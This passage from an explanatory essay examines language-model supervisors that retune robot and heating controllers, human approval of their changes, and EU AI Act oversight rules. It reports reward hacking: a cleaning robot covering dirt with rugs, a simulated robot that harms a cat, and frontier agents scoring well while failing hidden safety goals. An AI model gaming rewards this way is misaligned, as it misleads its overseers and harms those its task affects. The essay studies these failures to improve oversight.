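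It is weaker evidence about a supervisor that reads telemetry. A cat followed by a bloodstain strongly suggests harm, but a supervisor can't interpret a count of rugs unless it knows what is under them. The arm's supervisor also had a task description that stated what counted as failure, so it mainly had to compare measurements with that definition. Language models can also miss hidden goals. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* found that frontier models (2026) earned high observed rewards in small test worlds while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives. This is indirect evidence because those models were acting as agents, but a supervisor told to raise a score might make the same mistake.

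The supervisor can correct a problem only if a change it is permitted to make would fix it. For the arm, this was true by design, since the supervisor could change the collision penalty, which was too low in the aggressive recipe. But Rao and Advani keep the task objective outside the supervisor's authority. This stops the supervisor from lowering the standard for success, but also from correcting that standard if it is wrong.

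The cleaning robot shows that a supervisor may be unable to apply the remedy a problem needs. Covering a dirty cell earns 1 point, so the robot still makes a net gain if the penalty is below 1. If the penalty started at zero and the supervisor could at most double it at each step, the penalty would stay at zero. The penalty wasn't enough by itself either. Osei also trained the controller on 20 demonstrations of actual cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote those demonstrations, and the robot's performance on the real goal fell back towards that of the robot without a penalty. A supervisor that can change only numerical settings cannot supply demonstrations.

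Some exploits need a different kind of repair. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six categories of reward hacking, including exploiting bugs in the environment and interfering with the reward mechanism. An engineer would usually fix those two by changing code.

**The correction comes in time.** In simulation, a late correction wastes computing time but hurts no one. Whittingham's experiment depended on this, because GPT-4o-mini judged the episodes only after training had finished, and the simulated cat died in 6,240 of them.

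On a physical system, a supervisor that learns about a harm from its effects is too late to prevent the first occurrence. Limits and fallback controllers can act sooner, but then they provide the immediate protection, and the supervisor only makes a repeat less likely.

The controller doesn't keep the fault in another form. The best evidence is that Whittingham measured the cat's survival directly and found that it rose from 37.6% to 96.9%, so the robot had not merely learned to get a better score from the reward model.

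But a correction covers the fault only as someone described it. If Osei had penalised only rugs, the cleaning robot could still have gained a point by picking up a load and keeping it until the end. Whittingham gives the example of moving the retrained robot to a home with a dog. The robot has learned to avoid cats, so the dog might not be safe.

One way to catch this is to test the controller on something that neither it nor the supervisor has used. Rao and Advani withheld the final test results from the supervisor, which guards against tuning the controller to particular test attempts. But the final test used the same definition of success as training, so it would miss whatever that definition left out.

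The most direct support for the premise that someone checks the supervisor comes from systems in which a person approves every change. But a person can approve a change without understanding it.

### Asking a person first

Pershing, Stone and colleagues, in *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, tested this kind of approval on a small laboratory kit with two heaters and two temperature sensors, though the intended use is drug manufacturing. The controller uses model predictive control rather than reinforcement learning, but the approval step would work for either.

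The operator types a request in ordinary language. A language model, Gemma 3 12B, turns it into new settings, and a program asks the operator to answer "y" or "n" before sending them to the controller. When the operator asked for one temperature to respond faster and the other more slowly, the model cut the first temperature's time constant from 30 seconds to 5 and raised the second's to 60. The first temperature rose quickly but overshot its target by about 3°C. When the operator asked for no overshoot, the model raised both time constants to 60 seconds, which prevented overshoot, but it also proposed some changes that had no effect.

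An operator can approve a change without understanding its effect. In another request, the operator asked the system to keep one temperature between 38°C and 42°C and its heater between 20% and 70%. The model proposed limits that looked suitable, and the program applied them. The heater stayed in its range, but the temperature briefly went above 42°C, because the controller treats temperature limits as preferences and heater limits as strict. An operator who doesn't know this could approve the change believing that 42°C was a firm limit.

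The system is meant for plant operators who often lack the expertise to tune such a controller, yet they have to judge the tuning it proposes. They can still confirm that a proposal resembles their request and watch the temperatures afterwards. Pershing and colleagues conclude that human validation addresses safety requirements, but their four demonstrations didn't test whether operators would catch a bad proposal. A simple test would be to mix harmful proposals with good ones and count how many of the harmful ones operators reject.

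Approval also takes time. A person could review the 24 decisions the arm's supervisor makes per run. The heat-pump supervisor in Karlsruhe makes 288 a day, and a supervisor that decides every 2 seconds makes 43,200. For the faster systems, people would have to approve the permitted settings and ranges in advance and review a sample of decisions later. Rao and Advani's supervisor records its diagnosis and expected result for each change, which a reviewer could check against the telemetry. That record explains the supervisor's decision but not why the controller moved the arm as it did.

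### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that humans ("natural persons") can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. A language model is not a natural person, so placing one above a controller can't meet this requirement by itself. It could still help the human overseers, for example by summarising unusual behaviour, since the article allows for interface tools.

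Under the article, the people in charge must, as appropriate, be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the system or stop it in a safe state. They should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. The "y" or "n" prompt lets an operator refuse a change, but it does not by itself prevent automation bias, and someone who answers "y" all day may stop reading the proposals.

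As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets two dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms:

| High-risk systems | Date of application |
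|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A physical robot arm would probably be regulated through the EU's machinery rules instead. The amendment moves machinery to another part of Annex I and requires the Commission to add the high-risk requirements, including those on human oversight, to the machinery rules. Those additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

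Many supervised controllers may not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance gives the example of a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, which is high-risk because a failure could directly hurt people, and of a system that optimises a digital network, which is not. The energy-saving radio network that Shokouhi and Wong simulated would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, while a similar system running traffic lights would fall under it.

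Article 14 also applies while a system is in use. If a language model retuned a traffic-light controller only during training, people would still have to be able to oversee the controller once it was running on the street without the language model.
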